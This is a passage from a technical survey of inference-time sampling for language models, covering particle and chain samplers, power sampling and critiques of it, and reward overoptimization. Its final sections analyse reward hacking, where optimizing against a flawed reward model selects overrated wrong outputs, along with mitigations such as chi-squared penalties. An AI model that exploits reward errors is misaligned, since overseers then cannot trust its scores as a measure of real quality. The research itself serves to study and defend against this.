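The two families are closely related. Golowich and colleagues prove that a VGB walk visits exactly the same prefixes as a particle method in which each particle independently has a random number of children. The children of a prefix correspond to the forward moves that the walk makes from it before backing out. In the toy problem, the average number of children is 1/3 for A and 3 for B, the same factors that correct stepwise guidance. The particle method explores all branches of the tree together, while the walk explores them one after another.

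This difference matters most for speed on parallel hardware. The table shows how the proven bounds depend on the number of steps $T$ and the permitted distance $\delta$. It leaves out logarithms of $T$ and the constants for coverage and score errors, which differ between the theorems:

| Method | Total work | Consecutive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Particles, Zhu and Lu | T²/δ | T |
| Particles, Golowich and colleagues | T³/δ² | T |
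| Particles with restarts | T² log²(1/δ) | T per run |
| Corrected guidance | T³ log(1/δ) | T |
| VGB | T³ log(1/δ) | T² per walk |

Particles can all take their next step at the same time, so with enough computing capacity, running 1,000 particles takes about as long as running one, apart from the pauses for scoring and resampling. VGB has to make its moves in order, and QAlign has to finish each rewrite before starting the next, although it can run several chains in parallel. In Zhu and Lu's corrected guidance, unlike the other chains, the proposals don't depend on the current trajectory, so a system can generate them all in parallel and apply the acceptance rule afterward.

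Chains have the advantage when high accuracy matters. Reducing the distance to the target from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the required particles by 10 or 100, depending on the theorem, but only about doubles the number of chain iterations in a bound proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$. Particle methods with restarts scale nearly as well. In practice, the choice depends more on what is available. Particle methods are attractive when there is a good process reward model and the answer has to come quickly. A suffix chain needs only a score for finished solutions, but it should start near good ones and be able to move between different kinds, and the algorithm doesn't guarantee that it will mix within a realistic budget.

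Particle Gibbs sampling combines the two approaches by running a particle filter repeatedly and carrying one finished trajectory from each run into the next, where resampling cannot remove it. Puri and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-1B on 100 MATH500 problems and found no marked benefit over a single run with more particles and the same compute budget. However, several separate filters of 16 particles each scaled better overall than one large filter.

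## Using the model's own likelihood as the reward: power sampling

Power sampling scores a trajectory by the reference model's own probability, so it needs no checker or reward model. This relies on the assumption that a likely trajectory is more often correct than an unlikely one. Karan and Du (2025) proposed the method for reasoning in *Reasoning with Sampling*, based on the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on solutions it already produces. If that is right, sampling from a more concentrated version of the model should work about as well as training it with reinforcement learning.

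Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, write the implied reward as

$$r(s)=\beta(\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(s),\qquad \alpha>1$$

In the exponential form of the target, this gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)^{\alpha-1}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)^{\alpha}$$

$\pi^*$ is the power distribution, which raises the reference model's trajectory probabilities to the power $\alpha$ and normalizes them. The tilt temperature cancels, so $\alpha$ is the only setting. Using $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself as the reward with $\beta=1/(\alpha-1)$ gives the same target. Most experiments use $\alpha=4$, which corresponds to $\beta=1/3$ and makes a trajectory that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely. As $\alpha$ grows, all the probability moves to the single most likely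 trajectory.

With this reward, the objective $J$ that the target maximizes becomes

$$J(\mu)=\beta\,\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)]+H(\mu)\big)$$

where $H(\mu)$ is the entropy of $\mu$, a measure of how spread out it is. The power distribution is the best compromise between likely text and varied text. Nothing in the formula refers to correctness.

### Why a lower token temperature is not the same

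Lowering the token temperature to $1/\alpha$ raises every next-token probability to the power $\alpha$, so it may seem to give the same result. Karan and Du call this a common misconception and give a two-token counterexample, though its probabilities sum to only 0.90. In a corrected version, a model writes one of four texts, and $\alpha=2$:

| Text | Reference model | Power distribution | Token temperature 1/2 |
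|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| bc | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text and then adds up the squares for each first token. The one text that starts with a gets 0.4² = 0.16, and the three that start with b get 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 in total, so the first token is a 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then squares the totals, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for a and 0.6² = 0.36 for b, so the first token is b 69% of the time. This lowers the probability of the most likely text, ab, from 40% to 31%. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a separate paper with the same main title, show that the total variation distance between the two distributions can come arbitrarily close to 1 even for texts of two tokens.

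Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, work out exactly what low temperature leaves out. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token is

$$\pi^*(s_{t+1}\mid s_{1:t})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_{1:t})^{\alpha}\,\zeta(s_{1:t+1}),\qquad \zeta(s_{1:t})=\sum_{s_{t+1:T}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1:T}\mid s_{1:t})^{\alpha}$$

The first factor on its own gives low-temperature sampling. The second, $\zeta$, is large when the model puts most of its probability on a few continuations. In the example, a has only one continuation, so its $\zeta$ is 1, while b has three equally likely ones, so its $\zeta$ is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. Multiplying 0.36 by 1/3 gives the 0.12 above. The value of a prefix is its probability to the power $\alpha-1$, times $\zeta$, so $\zeta$ is another form of the value function and has the same drawback of requiring a sum over every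 possible continuation.

### When likely trajectories are wrong

Ji and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model guesses with probability 0.6 and is then right 55% of the time, or plans a calculation with probability 0.4 and is then right 95% of the time. Planning and answering correctly is the most likely trajectory, with probability 0.38. Sampling from the power distribution at $\alpha=4$ produces a plan 55% of the time and raises the success rate from the original model's 71% to 86%. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent produces a guess 84% of the time and a success rate of only 74%.

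In the earlier toy problem, the likeliest trajectory is a failed attempt at brute force (A). Treating each of the four trajectories as a single text, the power distribution at $\alpha=4$ is:

| Trajectory | Reference model | Fourth power | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then correct | 0.08 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| A, then wrong | 0.72 | 0.26874 | 0.9989 |
| B, then correct | 0.12 | 0.00021 | 0.0008 |
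| B, then wrong | 0.08 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |

The wrong trajectory gets 99.9% of the probability, so the success rate falls from 20% to about 0.1%. A better sampler would only produce the wrong trajectory more reliably.

This result assumes that each row is a single text, because the power distribution depends on how a group's probability is divided among its texts. Suppose the 0.72 is split equally among 100 wrong texts, each with a different mistake, while the other rows remain single texts. Each wrong text then has a probability of 0.0072, their fourth powers sum to almost zero, and the success rate rises to 86%. Power sampling therefore works when errors vary and correct solutions are similar, but fails when one mistake is so natural that the model makes it in nearly the same words every time.

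We need experiments to tell which case is more common. In early code-generation experiments by Chen and colleagues, choosing programs by average log-probability achieved only a small part of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought.

The same reasoning applies to behavior other than problem solving. Ji and colleagues warn that sharpening could amplify hazardous knowledge or bias in the reference model as effectively as it amplifies mathematical skill. They recommend using sharpening only on models that have had safety filtering or instruction tuning.

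### Karan and Du's sampler

Karan and Du sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Starting from a complete random solution could take very many iterations, so they build the text up in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The model extends the text by one block at token temperature $1/\alpha$.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block at the same temperature.
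3. The sampler accepts or rejects the rewrite, using the power distribution over texts of the current length as its target. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times before starting the next block.

QAlign, the suffix chain in the previous section, samples its rewrites from the reference model, so the token probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. Power sampling draws its rewrites at a lower temperature, and its acceptance rule requires the probability of every token.

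The intermediate targets also differ from the final one. In the ab example, after one token, the power distribution over unfinished texts gives b a probability of 69%, the same as low-temperature sampling does. Only a later rewrite that goes back to the first token can correct this.

The number of generated tokens grows with the square of the text's length, because each rewrite covers half of the existing text on average. For MATH500 solutions, which averaged 679 tokens, Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

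They compared the method with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which had trained the same models on competition mathematics with an answer checker. Besides MATH500, the tests were HumanEval (164 programming problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, where a language model judges the response against one from GPT-4 Turbo). All figures are percentages, and the AlpacaEval figure is a win rate adjusted for length:

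| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unaided | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low token temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unaided | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low token temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
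| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, unaided | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Low token temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

With the two Qwen models, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on mathematics, the subject GRPO trained on, and beats it on programming. The largest margin, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi, owes more to GRPO, which made that model worse at programming, than to power sampling. Lowering the token temperature, which takes almost no extra compute, accounts for well over half of power sampling's gain on MATH500 with all three models.

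Karan and Du also gave each method $k$ attempts per problem on MATH500, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO solved more problems than power sampling with one attempt, but fewer with two or more. GRPO's pass@k leveled off, while power sampling's stayed above the unaided model's until the two became equal at large $k$. Power sampling's accuracy was highest at $\alpha=4$ and changed little for values above 2.

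### Faster samplers

The rewrites must run one after another, so the method is slower in practice than you would expect from the token count. Two 2026 methods avoid this chain of rewrites.

Scalable Power Sampling, by Ji and colleagues, estimates $\zeta$ directly. At each step it considers eight candidates, has the reference model write eight short continuations of each, and averages the continuations' probabilities after raising each to the power $\alpha-1$. Dividing one noisy average by another introduces a bias, so the method corrects it with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each continuation left out in turn. Without the correction, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average.

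The time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 in the most favorable case, a factor of 11, and from 0.63 minutes to 0.25 in the least favorable. Accuracy matched or beat the original sampler's on all three benchmarks. But a plain majority vote over 16 samples was more accurate on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 78.9% against 75.8%.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle method with 64 particles. Each particle samples its next token at temperature $1/\alpha$, and its weight is multiplied by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power $\alpha$. In the ab example, sampling at low temperature picks *a* first 31% of the time and *b* 69%. At the next step, the weight is multiplied by 1 after *a* and by 1/3 after *b*, which restores the 57/43 split.

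Azizi and colleagues prove that, among proposals that don't look ahead, this temperature is the only one for which the weight doesn't depend on which token the particle draws. Weights still diverge between particles because some texts contain more uncertain stretches than others. To slow this divergence, the method raises $\alpha$ gradually over the first 100 tokens.

All the particles advance in parallel, so Power-SMC took only 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for Metropolis–Hastings. Its largest speedup over Metropolis–Hastings was a factor of 17.6. Power-SMC also had the highest accuracy of the training-free methods in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

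Another approach keeps the chain but chooses better positions to rewrite from. A random position usually falls within a routine calculation, and rewriting from there leaves the overall strategy unchanged. Zhou and colleagues start where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, and adjust the acceptance rule to keep the target the same. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also skips blocks without uncertain tokens and leaves out part of the adjustment. Its sampler is up to 12.6 times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings but only approximates the power distribution.

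Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. For unaided Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, Karan and Du report 21.3%, Zhou and colleagues 40.5%, and Azizi and colleagues 51.8%. When Zhou and colleagues reimplemented the two fast samplers, their MATH500 results for Qwen2.5-7B were within two points of the published ones, but their HumanEval results were 9 and 13 points lower.

### Whether the samplers reach the target

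Talwar and colleagues argue that none of the three main samplers reaches the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and that each in effect just keeps the most likely text it finds.

- **Metropolis–Hastings.** Competing blocks differ in log-probability by tens of nats. At large $\alpha$, this difference dominates the acceptance rule, so the chain accepts little except increases in likelihood. Over 400 steps, the chains stagnated instead of exploring.
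- **Rollout estimates.** The log-probabilities of long continuations differ by even more. At $\alpha=4$, a lead of 5 nats becomes a factor of $e^{15}$, about 3 million, so the best of eight continuations determines the average.
- **Power-SMC.** Within 64 tokens, the weights of 64 particles became so uneven that the set was worth only about 8 equally weighted ones. By the end, the particles shared 6 distinct beginnings. The likelihoods of the outputs barely changed with $\alpha$, although under the true target they should rise.

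If the samplers only select likely text, simpler selection should do as well. Talwar and colleagues tested best-of-N on samples drawn at token temperature 0.25, ranked by either total or average log-probability per token. A third baseline ran 16 samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four likeliest and copied them. They also built a more faithful approximation, Power-RLOO, which trains the model on the reward at the start of this section. Its training starts from low-temperature sampling, so the model only has to learn the $\zeta$ correction. The table shows the percentage correct at $\alpha=4$ for Qwen2.5-7B, in its base and instruction-tuned versions, and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct:

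| Method | Qwen base, MATH500 | Qwen base, GPQA | Qwen instruct, MATH500 | Qwen instruct, GPQA | Phi, MATH500 | Phi, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low token temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
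| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | no result | no result | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, selection with resampling comes within a point of Power-SMC for every model. Best-of-N by average log-probability gets 89% of Power-SMC's gain over the unaided Qwen base model, but only 55% of its gain over low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, Power-SMC gains little or nothing over low-temperature sampling.

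This is good evidence that likelihood-guided selection, rather than accurate sampling, produces most of the improvement from Power-SMC. It is weaker evidence about the other two samplers, which aren't in the table. The most successful baseline is also close to a particle method, except mainly that it always keeps the top four texts instead of drawing survivors at random in proportion to their weights.

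Power-RLOO's results complicate the critics' conclusion. It is the most faithful method, and with the instruction-tuned Qwen model it has the best result on both benchmarks, leading by 4.5 points on GPQA. With Phi, it falls behind Power-SMC on MATH500. Talwar and colleagues conclude that accurate sharpening helps only when the model is already well suited to the task. Their training loss equals the KL divergence from the target minus an unknown constant, so a falling loss means the model is getting closer to the target, but the loss doesn't measure how close it is.

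Their results also cast doubt on the claim that power sampling preserves diversity. Under Power-RLOO, pass@k fell as $\alpha$ rose, as expected from a sharper distribution, although mild sharpening at $\alpha=1.5$ improved it for large $k$. The high pass@k of Karan and Du's sampler may therefore be partly due to poor convergence, since separate chains that get stuck in different places produce varied answers.

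Other experiments suggest that better sampling does help. Zhou and colleagues compared their improved chain with best-of-N, which used the same number of tokens and ranked samples by average log-probability. The chain scored higher in all six comparisons when best-of-N sampled at the ordinary temperature, and in five of six when it sampled at a low temperature. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, moving the cuts to uncertain positions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9%.

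*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang et al., 2026) runs several chains at different values of $\alpha$ and lets neighboring chains exchange texts. A chain with a small $\alpha$ moves freely among texts, and exchanges pass the best ones it finds to the chain with the largest $\alpha$. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B scored 83.9% without power sampling, 82.2% with ordinary power sampling, 86.0% with several separate chains and 88.0% with exchanges. On three benchmarks with the newer Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary power sampling mostly did worse than no power sampling, while the version with exchanges did better on all three.

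Neither paper shows that its chain reaches the power distribution. A better search for likely text would produce the same gains.

### The pull toward short outputs

Power-RLOO has no result for the Qwen base model because training collapsed to very short outputs. Talwar and colleagues trace this to the target. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so short texts tend to have higher probabilities.

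Each long text has a low probability under the reference model, but there are many of them, so their total probability can still be high. Raising probabilities to a power removes this balance. Suppose the model stops immediately with probability $10^{-4}$ and otherwise writes 100 more tokens, each chosen from two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At $\alpha=4$, stopping has a weight of $(10^{-4})^4=10^{-16}$, while all the longer continuations together have a weight of about $(0.9^4+0.1^4)^{100}$, or $5\times10^{-19}$. Under the power distribution, stopping immediately is therefore about 200 times as likely as continuing.

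Samplers that don't reach the target distribution avoid this problem. Karan and Du's sampler produced slightly longer solutions than the unaided model, at 679 tokens against 600. Instruction-tuned models are also less prone to it, which Talwar and colleagues attribute to a strong learned prior over response length. Their best-of-N results for the Qwen base model fit this explanation. Ranking by total log-probability, the reward of the power distribution, gave 62.6% on MATH500, slightly worse than low temperature alone. Ranking by average log-probability per token, which removes most of the length penalty, gave 67.2%.

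Theodoropoulos and colleagues found a separate cause of shortening in the code for Karan and Du's sampler. Each rewrite can run only to the current end of the text, so once one stops early, later rewrites can shorten the text further but never lengthen it. The exact acceptance rule would reject these moves because they can't be reversed, but the code can accept them, and running more steps doesn't fix the problem. The version by Theodoropoulos's group lets every rewrite run to a fixed maximum length.

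### Why power sampling can make voting worse

Even when sharpening makes each sample more likely to be correct, a majority vote over the samples can become less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) give two reasons in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*.

The first, which they call coverage mismatch, is that a vote adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that lead to an answer, while the power distribution sharpens each trajectory's probability before adding them up. Suppose two trajectories with probability 0.2 each reach the correct answer, one with probability 0.3 reaches a wrong answer, and the remaining 0.3 is spread evenly over 30 other wrong answers. The correct answer wins a vote over many samples by 40% to 30%. At $\alpha=2$, its share rises to 46% because the scattered errors almost disappear, but the leading wrong answer rises to 52% and wins the vote. Pass@k still improves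 at every $k$, since it depends only on the correct answer's share.

The second reason, dose mismatch, is that the same $\alpha$ changes some problems far more than others. At $\alpha=4$, a gap of 0.5 nats between two trajectories multiplies their odds by 4.5, while a gap of 5 nats multiplies them by about 3 million. For $\alpha$ near 1, the KL divergence of the power distribution from the reference model is about

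$$\frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\big]$$

so the effect grows with the spread of the log-probabilities, which varies from problem to problem.

Yang and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted each solution by its probability to the power $\alpha-1=3$. Weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, for Nemotron-4B on LiveAoPSBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. A single solution scored 21.5% there. On a programming benchmark, weighting helped two of the three models.

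These figures come from reweighting ordinary samples, not from sampling the power distribution itself. With eight long solutions, cubing the probabilities often puts almost all the weight on one, so the weighted vote is close to choosing the most likely solution. Yang and colleagues found that a weighted vote and repeated Power-SMC runs chose the same answer on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But that vote used particles from a Power-SMC run instead of ordinary samples from the model, so the check doesn't validate the main experiment. The argument about coverage still holds, because it depends on the target distribution and not on the sampler.

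Their repair, SoftSat, addresses both problems. It replaces a solution's log-probability with its rank $u$ among the solutions to the same problem, scaled from 0 to 1, so the strength of the reweighting is similar for every problem. The weight is then based on

$$\exp\!\big(1-(1-\min\{u/0.75,\,1\})^2\big)$$

which rises with rank but is flat over the top quarter, so no single solution can dominate. With eight solutions, the likeliest gets less than twice the weight of the least likely.

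SoftSat beat the ordinary vote in five of the nine combinations, tied in one and lost in three, with differences between −1.0 and +1.5 points. It avoids the large losses mainly by staying close to an ordinary vote. Its small gains suggest that likelihood adds little to that vote.

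## What happens when the reward is wrong

A sampler that reaches its target exactly also reproduces every fault in the reward that defines the target. Suppose that the model in the toy problem occasionally writes a flawed solution that the reward model badly overrates. It does so with probability 0.001, and the solution gets a score of 3, while correct solutions get 1 and all other wrong ones get 0. The ordinary wrong solutions now have a total probability of 0.799. The exact exponential targets are:

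| β | Average score | True success rate | Share of the flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.20 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 55% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 2.86 | 6% | 93% |

The average score rises steadily down the table, but the true success rate peaks near $\beta=0.5$ and then falls sharply. This pattern is called overoptimization or reward hacking. Under the reference model, correct solutions are 200 times as likely as the flawed one. The flawed solution scores 2 points higher, so reweighting multiplies its odds relative to correct solutions by $e^{2/\beta}$. That factor is about 7 at $\beta=1$ and 55 at $\beta=0.5$, too small to offset the 200-fold difference, but it is about 3,000 at $\beta=0.25$.

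A less accurate sampler succeeds more often here. Soft best-of-N with $\beta=0.25$ succeeds about 87% of the time with 16 samples, because the flawed solution seldom appears among them. With 1,000 samples it succeeds 37% of the time, and with more its success rate approaches the target distribution's 6%.

The effect of a reward error depends on its size. If a right-or-wrong checker mistakenly accepted the same flawed solution, 0.2/0.201, or 99.5%, of accepted samples would still be correct.

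### Large errors and small ones

Best-of-N returns a correct solution if its samples include at least one correct solution and no flawed one, which has probability $0.999^N-0.799^N$:

| N | Average score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 59% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 96% |
| 100 | 1.19 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | below 0.01% |

A correct solution turns up about once in 5 samples and the flawed one about once in 1,000. When N is well above 5 and well below 1,000, the samples usually include a correct solution but not the flawed one. The success rate peaks at 97% with 24 samples.

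The exponential target's success rate never exceeds 55%. Best-of-8 succeeds 83% of the time at a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.93 nats, compared with 1.02 nats for the exponential target at $\beta=0.5$, so distance from the reference model doesn't explain the difference. Best-of-N does better because only the ranking of the scores affects its choice. If the flawed solution scored 30 instead of 3, the success rates in the second table would not change, but the exponential target would almost always return the flawed solution, even at $\beta=1$.

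Best-of-$n$ ignores the size of the error, which is a disadvantage when the error is small. With a score of 1.01, the flawed solution would still outscore every correct one, and best-of-1,000 would succeed only 37% of the time. The exponential target at $\beta=0.25$ would give the flawed solution roughly the same weight as a correct one and succeed 93% of the time.

### Measurements of overoptimization

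The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Measuring true quality at every level of optimization would take too many human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its preference labels, then optimized against the proxies with best-of-N and reinforcement learning. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold score first rose and then fell.

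In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used the same design with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with and without 25% label noise. Some proxies produced the same rise and fall in gold reward. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best policy was to use the reference model unchanged.

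Later experiments used answer checkers as the true reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with OASST, a small general-purpose reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N=512$. On tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

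How much performance falls depends on the reward model. Aminian and colleagues compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and used a language model to judge true quality. Performance degraded at large $N$ only with the weak reward model, and soft best-of-N limited the loss.

### Why more samples eventually hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much true reward a selection method can lose. Let $r^\star$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the score, both between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The quality of the score is its mean squared error on ordinary samples:

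$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(s)-r^\star(s))^2\big]$$

In the toy problem, this is 0.001 × 3² = 0.009, so the score looks accurate on typical output. The method competes with some better distribution $\nu$, and its regret is the average true reward under $\nu$ minus its own. How hard $\nu$ is to match depends on coverage, which they measure by

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\left[\frac{\nu(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right]$$

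This is the average factor by which $\nu$ raises the probability of its own outputs. If $\nu$ is the toy model conditioned on true success, $C=5$.

No amount of computation removes the effect of a bad score. For any method that samples from the reference model and looks up scores and probabilities, and any $C \ge 16$, there is a problem where the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. This is because the score contains too little information about the rare outputs that a good competitor makes more likely.

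For best-of-N with enough samples, they prove that the regret is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term covers the risk of not drawing a good solution, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term covers the risk of choosing an overrated one. Best-of-N never multiplies a trajectory's probability by more than $N$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error of the score on the selected outputs is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. In the toy problem with $N=1{,}000$, this bound is 3 and the actual overestimate is 1.9. Huang and colleagues construct problems where the regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors.

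The best compromise between the two terms gives a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the lower bound is of order $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Provably, no choice of $N$ avoids this gap in the worst case, because $N$ sets both how widely best-of-N searches and how strongly it selects. The critical $N$ also differs between prompts and cannot be determined from the scores.

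Best-of-N does reach the optimal rate if $\nu$ raises each trajectory's probability by at most a moderate factor $C_\infty$. It then needs about $C_\infty$ samples, up to a logarithmic factor. When the true reward is binary (correct or incorrect) and $\nu$ is the model conditioned on success, both $C$ and $C_\infty$ equal one over the success rate. Well-tuned best-of-N is therefore nearly optimal for problems with checkable answers.

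### Why a KL limit may not help

The usual defense against overoptimization is to keep the KL divergence from the reference model small. This works to some extent in the toy problem, since the collapse at $\beta=0.25$ comes with a divergence of 6.3 nats. But in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that a KL penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

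Let $p$ be the total probability, under the reference model, of the outputs whose scores exceed some high threshold. A sampler that draws from these outputs a fraction $\delta$ of the time, and from the reference model otherwise, has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most $\delta\ln(1/p)$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the divergence stays small even when these outputs are extremely rare.

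Suppose that the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t\geq 1$, which is a heavy tail with an average score of 1.5. Scores above 10,000 then have probability $10^{-12}$ and average 15,000. Drawing a fraction $\delta = 1/1000$ of outputs from those with such scores raises the average score by 15, but the KL divergence stays below 0.03 nats. If the high scores are errors unrelated to quality, the true reward doesn't improve. One can make the average score arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small by raising the threshold and shrinking $\delta$.

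If scores are normally distributed, equally rare outputs score only about 7 standard deviations above average, and the same sampler gains 0.007 in score. The penalty works in this case because a large gain in score requires a large divergence.

The problem also appears in the target itself. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is infinite for a heavy-tailed score at every $\beta$. Text of bounded length has a highest score, so $Z$ is finite, but the few highest-scoring outputs can still have almost all of the probability. Best-of-N ignores the size of the scores, but the top of its ranking is still mostly outputs with large scoring errors, so at large $N$ the true quality falls back toward the model's average.

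### A chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that reacts more strongly to rare outputs. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims at the distribution $\mu$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[\hat r(s)]-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\mu(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expectation in the second term is the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, half of this divergence is about 500,000, so the penalty easily outweighs the gain of 15 unless $\gamma$ is tiny.

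Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives the solution:

$$\mu(s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(s)-\lambda}{\gamma},\,0\right\}$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, so one overrated output gains much less. In the toy problem, this target succeeds 84% of the time at $\gamma=0.25$, 98% at $\gamma=0.1$ and 80% at $\gamma=0.01$, while the exponential target never exceeds 55%. It still fails if the penalty is weak enough, and at $\gamma=0.002$ it always returns the flawed solution.

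The sampler first draws $N$ solutions and finds the $\lambda$ for which their average weight is 1. In the second stage, it runs rejection sampling on a batch of samples, with $(R_{\max}-\lambda)/\gamma$ as the largest possible weight, and returns a plain sample if it accepts none. In the toy problem at $\gamma=0.1$, this stage takes about 25 attempts on average, against 933 for rejection sampling from the exponential target at $\beta=0.25$. The number of samples grows in proportion to $R_{\max}/\gamma$, up to a logarithmic factor, while for the exponential target it can grow exponentially in $R_{\max}/\beta$.

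Once $N$ is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\gamma C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\gamma}$$

This bound doesn't grow with $N$, because extra samples only bring the output closer to a fixed target that already includes the penalty. Performance can still drop from a lucky high at small $N$, but not below the level the bound guarantees. Choosing $\gamma=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes the bound proportional to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, the best possible rate. In the toy problem, this $\gamma$ is about 0.042, and samples from the target succeed 95% of the time. In practice, $\varepsilon$ and $C$ are unknown, so $\gamma$ needs tuning.

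In the experiments, Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with their method at its best $\gamma$, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The figures are the percentage lift in accuracy over the unaided model:

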